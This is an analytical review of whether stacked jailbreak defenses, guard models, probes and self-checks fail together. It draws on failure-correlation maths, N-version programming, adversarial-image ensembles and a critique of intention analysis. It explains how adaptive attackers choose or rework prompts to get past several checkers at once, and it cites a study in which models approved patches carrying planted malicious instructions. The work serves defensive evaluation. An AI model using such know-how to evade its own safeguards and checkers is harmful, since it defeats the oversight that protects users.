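# Do layered safety checks fail together when a model screens its own inputs?

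## What it means for two safety checks to be independent

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Better training has lowered the success rate of jailbreak attempts, but the rate remains fairly high, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to produce.

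Developers therefore put further checks around the model. The *response model* writes the answer the user sees, and a *checker* is any component that judges a request or a reply and can block it. Some checkers act on the request before the response model answers, and others read the finished reply before the user gets it. A checker may be a *guard model*, which is a separate model trained or prompted to classify text as harmful. It may also be a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the response model's internal activations, or a fixed rule such as a list of forbidden terms. The response model can also run a *self-check*, in which it analyses the request before answering or reviews its own reply afterwards. This is attractive because the developer has no second model to train or host. How much protection it adds depends on whether the check fails in the same cases as the model it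 checks.

Several safeguards around one response model form a *stack* if an attack must get past all of them to succeed. Stacking is a form of *defense in depth*, an idea much older than AI. Nuclear plant operators, for example, rely on sound normal operation but also keep surveillance systems and emergency plans in case it breaks down. The idea is usually illustrated with James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice, its weaknesses are holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, use the model to explain why AI developers are adopting defense in depth. They add that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, could still bypass safeguards about half the time.

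In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases, but if their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together one time in ten, and nine of them are useless. Dung and Mai ask which case is closer to the truth for methods of training AI systems to be safe, a question that applies equally to checkers. They assess seven such methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three methods that are easiest to adopt (training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision) share almost all their failure conditions because they rely on the same training pipeline. Dung and Mai base this finding on argument, not measurements,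 and call their analysis exploratory.

### What a checker can share with the response model

Two components can share weights, context, training data or a model family. The *weights* are the numerical parameters a model learns in training. The *context* is the text the model is given when it produces its next words, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and its own earlier answers. *Training data* is the text a model learned from. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or an ancestor model.

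A self-check in the same conversation shares the response model's weights, training data, family and context. If the developer instead opens a new conversation and pastes in only the text to be judged, the checker has a *fresh context*. It still shares the weights, training data and family, but it no longer has the exchange that produced the text.

| Checker | Weights | Context | Training data | Model family |
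|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, same conversation | same | same | same | same |
| Self-check, fresh context | same | different | same | same |
| Guard model, same family | different | usually different | largely the same | same |
| Guard model, another developer | different | usually different | partly the same | different |
| Fixed rule | none | none | none | none |

A probe is hard to place in the table because it has a few weights of its own, but its input is whatever the response model's weights compute from the current context.

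Context can change how a model rates a piece of work even when the weights stay the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) presented the same work either in the model's own turn or in a new conversation as a user's submission. Across ten models, the work tended to get more favorable ratings in the model's own turn. For software patches, where tests settle whether a patch works, the probability that a working patch outranked a broken one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch sat in one of the model's earlier turns, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single turn. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted malicious instruction when the patch appeared in its own turn. Telling the model that it had written the text had little effect, so the bias seems to come mostly from the text's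 position in the conversation. Similarly, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models left errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors came from outside.

But a fresh context doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had one model review them under different conditions. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. However, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which Song could not distinguish from the fresh-session result. All these scores are low, and none of the experiments involved a jailbreak.

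The checker's context also determines whether it receives an attacker's prompt. The checker receives the prompt if it works in the original conversation or in a fresh context that includes the user's request. A fresh context that holds only the reply leaves the prompt out.

The other two kinds of sharing are harder to remove. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to some 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time; random choice among the wrong answers would have given about 13%. Sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture by about 8. Accurate models made similar mistakes even when they had different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*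 (2025) also reports that errors grow more alike as models become more capable. Choosing a checker from another company therefore removes only part of the overlap. One reason, according to Ghanem (2026) in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is that companies train on much the same public text. Ghanem also points out that independence is a property of a pair of components, so the same checker may be independent of one response model and closely tied to another.

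### The joint miss rate

What matters for a stack is how often all its checkers miss the same harmful case. This is the *joint miss rate*. Take two checkers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the rate at which both miss as

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ is the *failure correlation*, the correlation coefficient between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The formula is exact. To derive it, we record 1 for each case a checker misses and 0 for each case it doesn't. The product of the two checkers' entries is 1 when both miss and 0 otherwise, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is φ times the product of the two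 standard deviations. A column of zeros and ones with average p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)).

Now let each checker miss 10% of harmful cases. The formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09φ.

- At φ = 0 the joint miss rate is 1%.
- At φ = 0.5 it is 5.5%.
- At φ = 1 it is 10%, and the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

At the middle value, a harmful request that slips past the first checker has a 55% chance of slipping past the second, compared with 10% if the checkers were independent. The second checker still cuts the overall miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, correlation reduces the gain from another layer but doesn't eliminate it, provided the new layer blocks something the old one admits.

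Each added checker can also raise the *false refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, and can never lower it, because a stack refuses a request whenever any one of its checkers flags it. If two checkers each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block nearly 10%. A checker that mostly catches the same harmful requests as another may therefore add too little safety to justify annoying more users.

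The formula applies only when both checkers judge the same input, so it doesn't hold if an early layer rewrites the prompt before a later one receives it. Also, φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, so checkers with different miss rates can be completely redundant and still have a middling φ.

### Independently written programs

Engineers who wanted very reliable software proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority's output is used. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

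Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the study. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a carefully tested reference version.

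The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. Eight programs failed at once in two of those cases.

One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them too. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in total, so by chance we would expect less than one shared failure. φ for this pair is only about 0.59, but that is the highest value their unequal failure rates allow. Reading it as a moderate relationship would miss that the Irvine program was no help on the inputs where the Virginia program failed.

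Programs from different universities shared faults, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Some were simple geometry mistakes. For instance, more than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested, as one of several explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make mistakes in the same place. They cautioned that they had studied versions of only one small program, and that their result did not mean N-version programming never works, only that it may improve reliability less than calculations assuming independence predict.

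*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) is a direct successor to this experiment, with AI systems as the programmers. Five coding agents running 23 different models wrote programs from the same specification, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. These programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agents and each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs had computed the wrong kind of circle around three points. Majority voting among three programs left these common failures in place but still helped by removing failures peculiar to one program. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419.

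### Case difficulty

The hunch that some inputs are just harder already had a mathematical form. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the whole population of programs that different programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Now pick two programs at random. Their authors have never met, and on any given input x both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the mean of θ², which is the same as

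joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the programs' failure rates, which is how often they would fail together if they were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. So any variation in difficulty makes the programs fail together more often than they would if they were independent, even without copying or common training.

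Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. A fair draw selects the condition before both coins are tossed. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The tosses are independent once the condition is fixed, but overall the coins match slightly more often than independent coins would because the condition affects both.

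For checkers, θ(x) is the chance that a checker misses harmful case x. Later work on redundant software, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, uses the term "difficulty" for inputs, and *case difficulty* here means how readily a harmful request succeeds whatever the defense. Suppose half of all harmful cases are easy, with θ = 0, and the other half are hard, with θ = 0.2. Each checker then misses 10% overall, so independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1%. The true rate exceeds this by the variance of θ, which is 0.01, so it is 2%. This matches a direct calculation, since both checkers miss 4% of the hard half and none of the easy half.

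The doubling compounds as checkers are added. With three such checkers, the joint miss rate is 0.4%, against a prediction of 0.1%, and with ten it is 512 times the prediction. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, where no program failed on about 99% of inputs, a majority vote among five versions reduced failures by roughly two orders of magnitude, compared with the more than five orders of magnitude predicted under independence.

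In the example with easy and hard cases, φ is about 0.11 even though the two checkers share no components and don't influence each other. A positive correlation between a model and its self-check could therefore come from their shared weights, the difficulty of the cases, or both. To attribute it to the weights, a study has to account for difficulty first, as Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to do when they measured a stack of seven safeguards on two different response models.

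Different kinds of checker can have difficulty with different cases. Ghanem gives each component its own difficulty function, so the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance between the two functions. If the requests that defeat one checker tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. This is the best argument for mixing different kinds of checker. A self-check seems unlikely to gain this benefit, because whatever makes a request hard for the response model to recognise as harmful will probably make it hard for the same weights on a second reading.

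### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

All the rates above are averages over some collection of cases. One such average comes from a *fixed test*, in which evaluators write attack prompts in advance, without regard to the defense, and count how many succeed. The result is usually an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the attacker obtains a harmful answer. But attackers can use requests that aren't in the evaluators' collection.

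In the earlier example, the two checkers had a joint miss rate of 2%. An attacker who has worked out which half of the cases is hard will send requests only from that half. Each request then gets past both checkers with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, even though neither checker has become worse. Over ten independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, about 34%. A developer who had multiplied the two average miss rates would have expected 1% per try and a little under 10% over ten.

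Assuming that tries are independent can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same text, repeating a prompt won't help, so the attacker has to vary it. But attackers can also learn from each refusal, so later tries may be better than the first. Bengio and colleagues cite a success rate of about 50% within ten attempts, which would correspond to roughly 7% per try if the tries were independent.

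An attacker can do more than choose hard cases. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises or optimizes the attack against the particular defense it faces. The defender cannot measure a request's difficulty once and treat it as fixed, because the attacker keeps reworking the request until it becomes a hard case. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that neither a correlation measured on shared prompts nor separate attacks on each safeguard will predict what an attacker achieves against the assembled stack. If each checker fails on a different sort of prompt, the attacker needs one prompt that gets past both, and such prompts may be rare or may not exist. In that case the stack is stronger than the separate results suggest. But if a single change to the prompt gets past both checkers, a low φ on a fixed test does not mean the stack will stop the attack. This second possibility is more worrying for a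 self-check, particularly in the same conversation, where the text that misled the response model is still in the context when the same weights judge the result.

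## Combined weak defenses in image recognition

The claim that several weak defenses do not add up to a strong one comes from research on image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no important difference, but a classifier that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Attackers can find such alterations for almost any image. Defenders have tried to label the altered images correctly and to detect and reject them.

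By 2017 researchers had broken many individual defenses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining some of them would work better. They tested three combinations against adaptive attacks by an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and its defenses. The images came from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of object).

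The attacks succeeded so often that success rates barely differ between defenses. *Distortion*, meaning how much the attacker had to change the image, is more informative. He and colleagues measured it by squaring the change in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A defense that forces more distortion does some good even if the attack succeeds, because people will notice a large enough change.

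### Defenses designed to work together

*Feature squeezing*, by Xu, Evans and Qi, simplifies the image in two ways. Reducing the color depth rounds every pixel to one of a few values, which removes small changes to many pixels. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The two methods were supposed to complement each other because an attacker who avoids one kind of change tends to rely on the other. The system runs the classifier on the original image and both simplified versions, and rejects the image if the three results differ too much. On a fixed test with half the images adversarial, it was right 99.74% of the time.

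The adaptive attacker beat each method separately, and then the whole system, on every image. Average distortions were as follows.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Reduced color depth only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, attacks needed 23% more distortion to defeat the combination than to defeat reduced color depth alone. He et al. call the resulting distortion "still very small", which is debatable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote that people begin to notice something wrong with MNIST digits at a distortion of about 3.8.

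On CIFAR-10 the combination seems weaker than one of its parts. This is odd, because an image that fools the combined detector will usually also fool the classifier after color reduction. The likely explanation is that these figures are the smallest distortions the attacks found, and smaller ones may exist. The figures show that a defense can be beaten at a given distortion, but not that it holds against smaller ones.

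Abbasi and Gagné's *specialists+1* ensemble combines a generalist classifier, trained on all the digits, with specialists trained on subsets of them. For each digit, one specialist is trained only on the digits that digit is most often mistaken for under attack, and another is trained on the rest. Abbasi and Gagné expected that an attacker could not fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once, so disagreement among them would reveal the attack. He et al. picked a wrong digit at random for each MNIST image and altered the image to make all the relevant classifiers agree on that digit. They succeeded every time, with an average distortion of 2.50, which they report as 81% more than for a single ordinary classifier.

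That figure probably overstates the ensemble's strength. The baseline appears to be the 1.38 in the table above, which comes from attacks that could aim for any wrong answer, and forcing a particular wrong answer is harder. Because He and colleagues didn't also attack the specialists one by one, we can't tell how much the combination added to its parts. The ensemble was weaker than average against the confusions its specialists were built around. When the chosen digit was one that the true digit is often mistaken for, the average distortion was only 1.86.

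### Three unrelated detectors

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that were not designed to work together, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network that takes the pixels as input. Metzen and colleagues' detector uses the activations of the classifier's inner layers, much as a probe uses a language model's activations. Feinman and colleagues' detector flags an image if its activations in the last hidden layer are unlike those of training images with the same label. The three detectors examine different stages of the classifier's work, so one might hope they would miss different images.

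Carlini and Wagner had already beaten the three detectors separately. On CIFAR-10, Gong's detector raised the distortion needed to fool it by less than 5%, and Metzen's by 34%. Feinman's didn't work at all on that dataset, and 80% of the time it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original. He et al. found that combining all three raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, or by about 60%, which is still too little for people to see. They give no success rate for this attack. The two studies started from different baselines, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the combination seems to have been somewhat stronger than its best member.

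### Why the combinations added so little

Among the images within some small distance of an original, each defense fails to flag some that the classifier gets wrong. If these sets of missed images are large and overlap, an attacker can easily find one image that gets past every defense, even if most adversarial examples picked at random would be caught by at least one detector.

To check for overlap, He and colleagues built images to evade one detector and tried them on the others. Images built against Metzen's detector also evaded Gong's 51% of the time, and images built against Gong's evaded Metzen's 43% of the time. Images built against Feinman's evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Feinman's detector hardly works on CIFAR-10, so those images are probably much like ordinary adversarial examples. A fair guess, then, is that Gong's and Metzen's detectors each miss about 20%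 of images not aimed at either. Aiming at one of them more than doubled the chance of evading the other. Feinman's detector missed over 90% of the images built against the other two, but this is weak evidence of overlap because it would have missed most images anyway.

Work on undefended classifiers suggests that the open regions are large. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the directions, all at right angles to each other, in which they could alter an MNIST digit to fool a network. They found 44 on average, and 25 of these also fooled a second network with more layers. Random mixtures of such directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. With two networks of another type, only about 2 of 15 directions also fooled the second network, though random mixtures still fooled it 63% of the time.

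Overlap isn't inevitable, since Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which attacks did not carry over between two simple kinds of classifier. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that alterations to the raw image carry over between classifiers, while alterations directly to a classifier's internal representation hardly do. So two classifiers can make the same mistake on the same pixels even though they represent those pixels differently.

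### Ensembles trained on adversarial examples

The defenses that He and colleagues combined had not been trained to resist an attack on the combination. In *adversarial training*, developers generate adversarial examples against a classifier as it learns and train it to label them correctly. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues applied this method in *Strength in Numbers* (2018) to ensembles that average the outputs of several networks. At every training step, they attacked the ensemble as if it were a single classifier.

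They then tested the ensemble against an attacker who had full access to all of it and could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack in this comparison was as follows:

| Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 4% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 44% |
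| One network of double size, adversarial training | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

The first two rows support He and colleagues, since adding a second ordinary network did not help. The last three rows compare classifiers of roughly equal size, and training the pair together improved the result by about five percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 95% for the ordinary network to 87% for the pair.

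Grefenstette and colleagues also trained four networks together and attacked each one alone. The best kept 44% accuracy and the worst 24%, while the four together kept about 50%. The ensemble was therefore more robust than its best member, though it still misclassified about half of the attacked images. On unaltered images, the individual networks were right only 49% to 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the ensemble, which suggests that joint training had led them to specialize in different parts of the task.

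### ATHENA and the case for many diverse defenses

Another reply is that two or three defenses are too few. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) built ensembles of 72 weak defenses for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs with a hundred categories. Each weak defense is a classifier trained on images changed by one transformation, such as rotation, compression or noise removal. Each transformation disturbs the attacker's alteration differently, so an alteration that survives one may not survive the others. Adding defenses generally lowered error rates against attacks aimed at an undefended classifier, and mixing transformations mostly worked better than using variations on a single one.

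Meng and colleagues also tested ATHENA against an attacker who knew all 22 classifiers and the voting rule. The attacks succeeded 7.4% of the time when the alteration was limited to 5% of the size of the image, with both measured as distances. When the limit was 27.5%, 71.8% succeeded, and the average altered image fooled 18 of the 22 classifiers. Each of these images took 34 seconds to make, about 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended classifier.

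Meng and colleagues argue that such heavy alterations are easy to detect, and report that a detector caught 89.8% of them on MNIST. But the attacker had built the images to fool the classifiers, without also trying to evade the detector. The detector was adapted from Feinman's code, and Carlini and Wagner had evaded Feinman's density detector on MNIST three years earlier. The low success rate at 5% is also less reassuring than it looks, because Meng and colleagues chose a fast attack method to save computing time, and He and colleagues had warned that this method can fail where slower ones succeed.

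Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, tested an ensemble of the same design, again with 72 transformations of MNIST digits and an attacker who had full knowledge. They separated the 14 transformations that can be undone, such as shifts and rotations, from the 58 that can't, such as compression. Among the classifiers trained on reversible transformations, images built against one fooled another about 60% of the time, and an attack on a single member cut the ensemble's accuracy to about 33% on average. Ensembles of irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy, but the researchers had to use weaker attacks on them because the ones designed for the ensemble didn't work. Adding members made little difference, and Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited protection came mostly from the irreversible transformations.

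A later defense, *ensemble everything everywhere*, takes all its votes from the layers of a single network, which processes the image at several resolutions. This is closer to a self-check than the other ensembles, because the votes are computed with mostly the same network weights. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it with full knowledge of its design. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack fell from 62% in a standard test to 11% in theirs, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 48% to 14%.

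These are corrected figures. The first version of the report put accuracy near zero, but a programming error had let the alterations grow to as much as 20 times the permitted size. Fort (2025) described the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* and measured more than 20% accuracy for a larger version of his defense on CIFAR-100. He added that some of the successful attacks also changed what people saw, and that a lecture audience took an altered house for a road. Even by his preliminary figure, though, the attacker may succeed nearly four times in five.

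### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detectors have only a limited advantage over classifiers, even though they only need to notice that something is wrong with an image and don't have to say what it shows.

In the theorem, a *detector* is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on an original image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. An ordinary classifier can't reject, so to be robust up to some distance it must correctly label every image within that distance. Tramèr proves that any detector robust up to ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2 on at least the same share of images.

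The classifier first runs the detector on an image that an attacker may have altered. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that one.

If the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2 from x, the search is certain to find an image the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is at most ε from x. At that distance the detector never gives a wrong label, so the label must be right. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

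This classifier is impractical because searching all nearby images is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no additional training data, and evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a claim to detect attacks at distance ε should surprise us as much as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2.

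Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Such claims arose mainly because most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. Claims with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem well. The best guaranteed classifier reached 39% at a limit of 4/255 per pixel, and the best guaranteed detector reached 37% at 8/255.

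A classifier with several detectors, which rejects an image whenever any of them flags it, still counts as a single detector under the theorem. So however many detectors it has, the system can be robust at no more than twice the distance that the best possible classifier could achieve with unlimited search.

The theorem requires a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning a direct path is never longer than a detour, and Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image. It also doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because an attacker can rewrite a prompt completely and no agreed distance limits the changes. But tests with fixed attacks have been just as misleading for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90%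 of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

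## Intention analysis: the model examines the request, then answers it

Many jailbreaks hide a harmful question in a long scenario that looks harmless. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) suspected that models focus on the scenario and overlook the question. Their defense, *intention analysis*, makes the model state what the user wants before it answers. It requires only prompting, so it is about the easiest self-check a developer could add.

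### The two stages

Let P_sys be the developer's standing instructions and P_usr the user's message, including any jailbreak. In stage one, the developer puts an instruction I_rec in front of the message and runs the model:

R₁ = LLM(P_sys, I_rec ⊕ P_usr)

The symbol ⊕ means the two texts are joined. I_rec is an instruction for the model to identify the intention behind the message, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, and not to answer it yet. The reply R₁ should begin with the words "The essential intention of the query is".

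In stage two, the conversation continues with a second instruction, I_ct:

R₂ = LLM(P_sys, I_rec ⊕ P_usr, R₁, I_ct)

I_ct tells the model to answer the original message with this intention in mind and to strictly follow its own safety restrictions. The user sees only R₂.

P_usr appears in both formulas, so the model reads the attacker's text again when it writes its final answer. Both stages use the same weights and take place in the same conversation, so they are not independent checks. Stage one also can't block a request by itself, because no rule stops the request when R₁ describes a harmful intention. The model can identify the intention as harmful and still comply. Intention analysis is therefore closer to one response model with a longer prompt than to two separate checkers.

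### Results on fixed attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models against up to five kinds of attack, some written by people and some produced by automated search. They compared intention analysis with several other defenses, including an *input check*, in which the same model only judges whether the request is harmful. Average attack success rates were as follows.

| Model | No defense | Input check | Intention analysis |
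|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5% | 34.0% | 2.92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.6% | 2.85% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | 42.8% | 1.11% |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 70.0% | 17.8% | 8.34% |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 60.0% | 10.1% | 3.73% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 23.5% | 10.1% | 0.03% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 13.8% | 3.60% | 0.06% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.96% | 1.63% | 0.16% |

Zhang and colleagues report lower input-check averages for MPT-30B and DeepSeek-67B (14.3% and 8.06%), apparently because they divided the sum of four results by five.

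The comparison is also a little unfair to the input check, because its figures probably count every request the check missed, including those the model would then have refused. On Llama2-7B, 7.5% of one collection of jailbreaks got past the check, but the undefended model gave harmful answers to only 1.0% of that collection, and adding a check can't increase the number of harmful answers. For Vicuna-7B, the separate results imply that the check and model together would have failed on between 35% and 49% of attacks, which is still far more than with intention analysis.

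Intention analysis had moderate drawbacks. Vicuna-7B took 17.3 seconds per request instead of 10.2. To test general helpfulness, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older model. Llama3-8B's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%, while Vicuna-13B's rose slightly. A version that uses less compute puts both instructions in a single prompt. It worked nearly as well as the two-stage version on Vicuna-13B, but on ChatGLM-6B, 39.0% of one set of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 6.12% against the two-stage version.

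### When the stated intention is wrong

If stage one worked as a check, corrupting its output should make most of the previously successful attacks succeed again. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 320 jailbreak prompts from online communities by replacing the intentions in R₁ with a placeholder or random tokens. They also varied the share of intentions they left intact.

Attack success rose as more intentions were corrupted, but it stayed below 10% even when all of them were. On the full collection, Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers 48.4% of the time with no defense and 3.42% of the time with intention analysis working normally. For a model like this, a rate under 10% means that more than four-fifths of the improvement doesn't depend on getting the intention right.

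Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the format of the conversation. They compare it to the known result that replacing the correct answers in a prompt's worked examples with random ones does little harm as long as the layout stays the same. Earlier refusals could also explain it. In their published examples, the model often refuses the request in stage one as well as stating its intention, and any refusal left in R₁ would make a second one more likely. The reminder about safety restrictions in I_ct may help too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a defense that only wraps the request in safety reminders left Vicuna-7B at 41.3% on the same collection. Testing a first turn about a neutral subject, followed by the usual I_ct, would have helped separate these explanations.

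Correctly recognizing the intention is not enough to prevent harmful answers either. On another collection of requests, MPT-30B stated the intention in nearly every case, by Zhang and colleagues' measure, but still gave harmful answers to about 19% of the requests. Vicuna-7B had a similar recognition rate and gave harmful answers to only 0.3%. So a model can state the intention and still comply, or refuse without stating the intention in a usable form.

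Zhang and colleagues also had Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B analyse intentions for each other, so that the model analysing a request didn't share weights with the model answering it. On the prompts from online communities, Vicuna-7B's attack success rate was 2.89% with its own analysis and 1.93% with the larger model's. Vicuna-13B's was 0.64% with its own and 1.25% with the smaller model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the smaller model is good enough to do the analysis. But the experiment can't show whether independent analysis would help, because replacing the analysis with nonsense also made only a modest difference. The two models are also closely related, having been trained on the same set of user conversations, and in every condition the target model reads the attacker's text again before it answers.

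To explain why the method works, Zhang and colleagues measured *attention*, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. Without a defense, Vicuna-13B put heavy weight on the jailbreak text surrounding the harmful question. With intention analysis, it put less weight on that text in both stages and every layer, and more on the user's intention. This is consistent with the idea that the method reduces the jailbreak text's influence, but it is weak evidence of a cause. Attention weights sum to one, so adding any text to a prompt reduces the weight on the rest, and nobody showed that shifting attention alone would make the model refuse.

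A defense can reduce harmful answers by making the model more cautious about all requests, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, separated these two effects in models that accept images as well as text. They found that defenses which rework the request, including intention analysis, mainly have the second effect. But intention analysis brought only a tiny improvement. On one benchmark, it raised the share of harmful requests refused from 6% to 7% for the smaller of two models and from 10% to 11% for the larger.

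### How the results were scored

Both main measurements in the 2024 study are crude. Zhang and colleagues counted a model as having recognised the intention if R₁ opened with the phrase they had told it to use. They report that replies which start this way go on to analyse the intention correctly, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. Asked for help in evicting the residents of a neighborhood by any means necessary, ChatGLM-6B opens with the right phrase but describes the aim as demolition "while ensuring the safety and well-being of the residents". Their rule counts this reply as a success. It also counts an immediate refusal without the phrase as a failure, which is why the heavily safety-trained Llama2-7B appears to be poor at recognising intentions.

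For every attack set except the prompts from online communities, the evaluation measured safety by searching each answer for phrases that usually accompany a refusal, including "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!". An answer that warns the user that something is illegal and then explains how to do it would count as safe. This method probably overstates the safety of intention analysis more than that of the other defenses, since its instructions ask the model to consider ethics and legality, which encourages words like "illegal" and "unethical".

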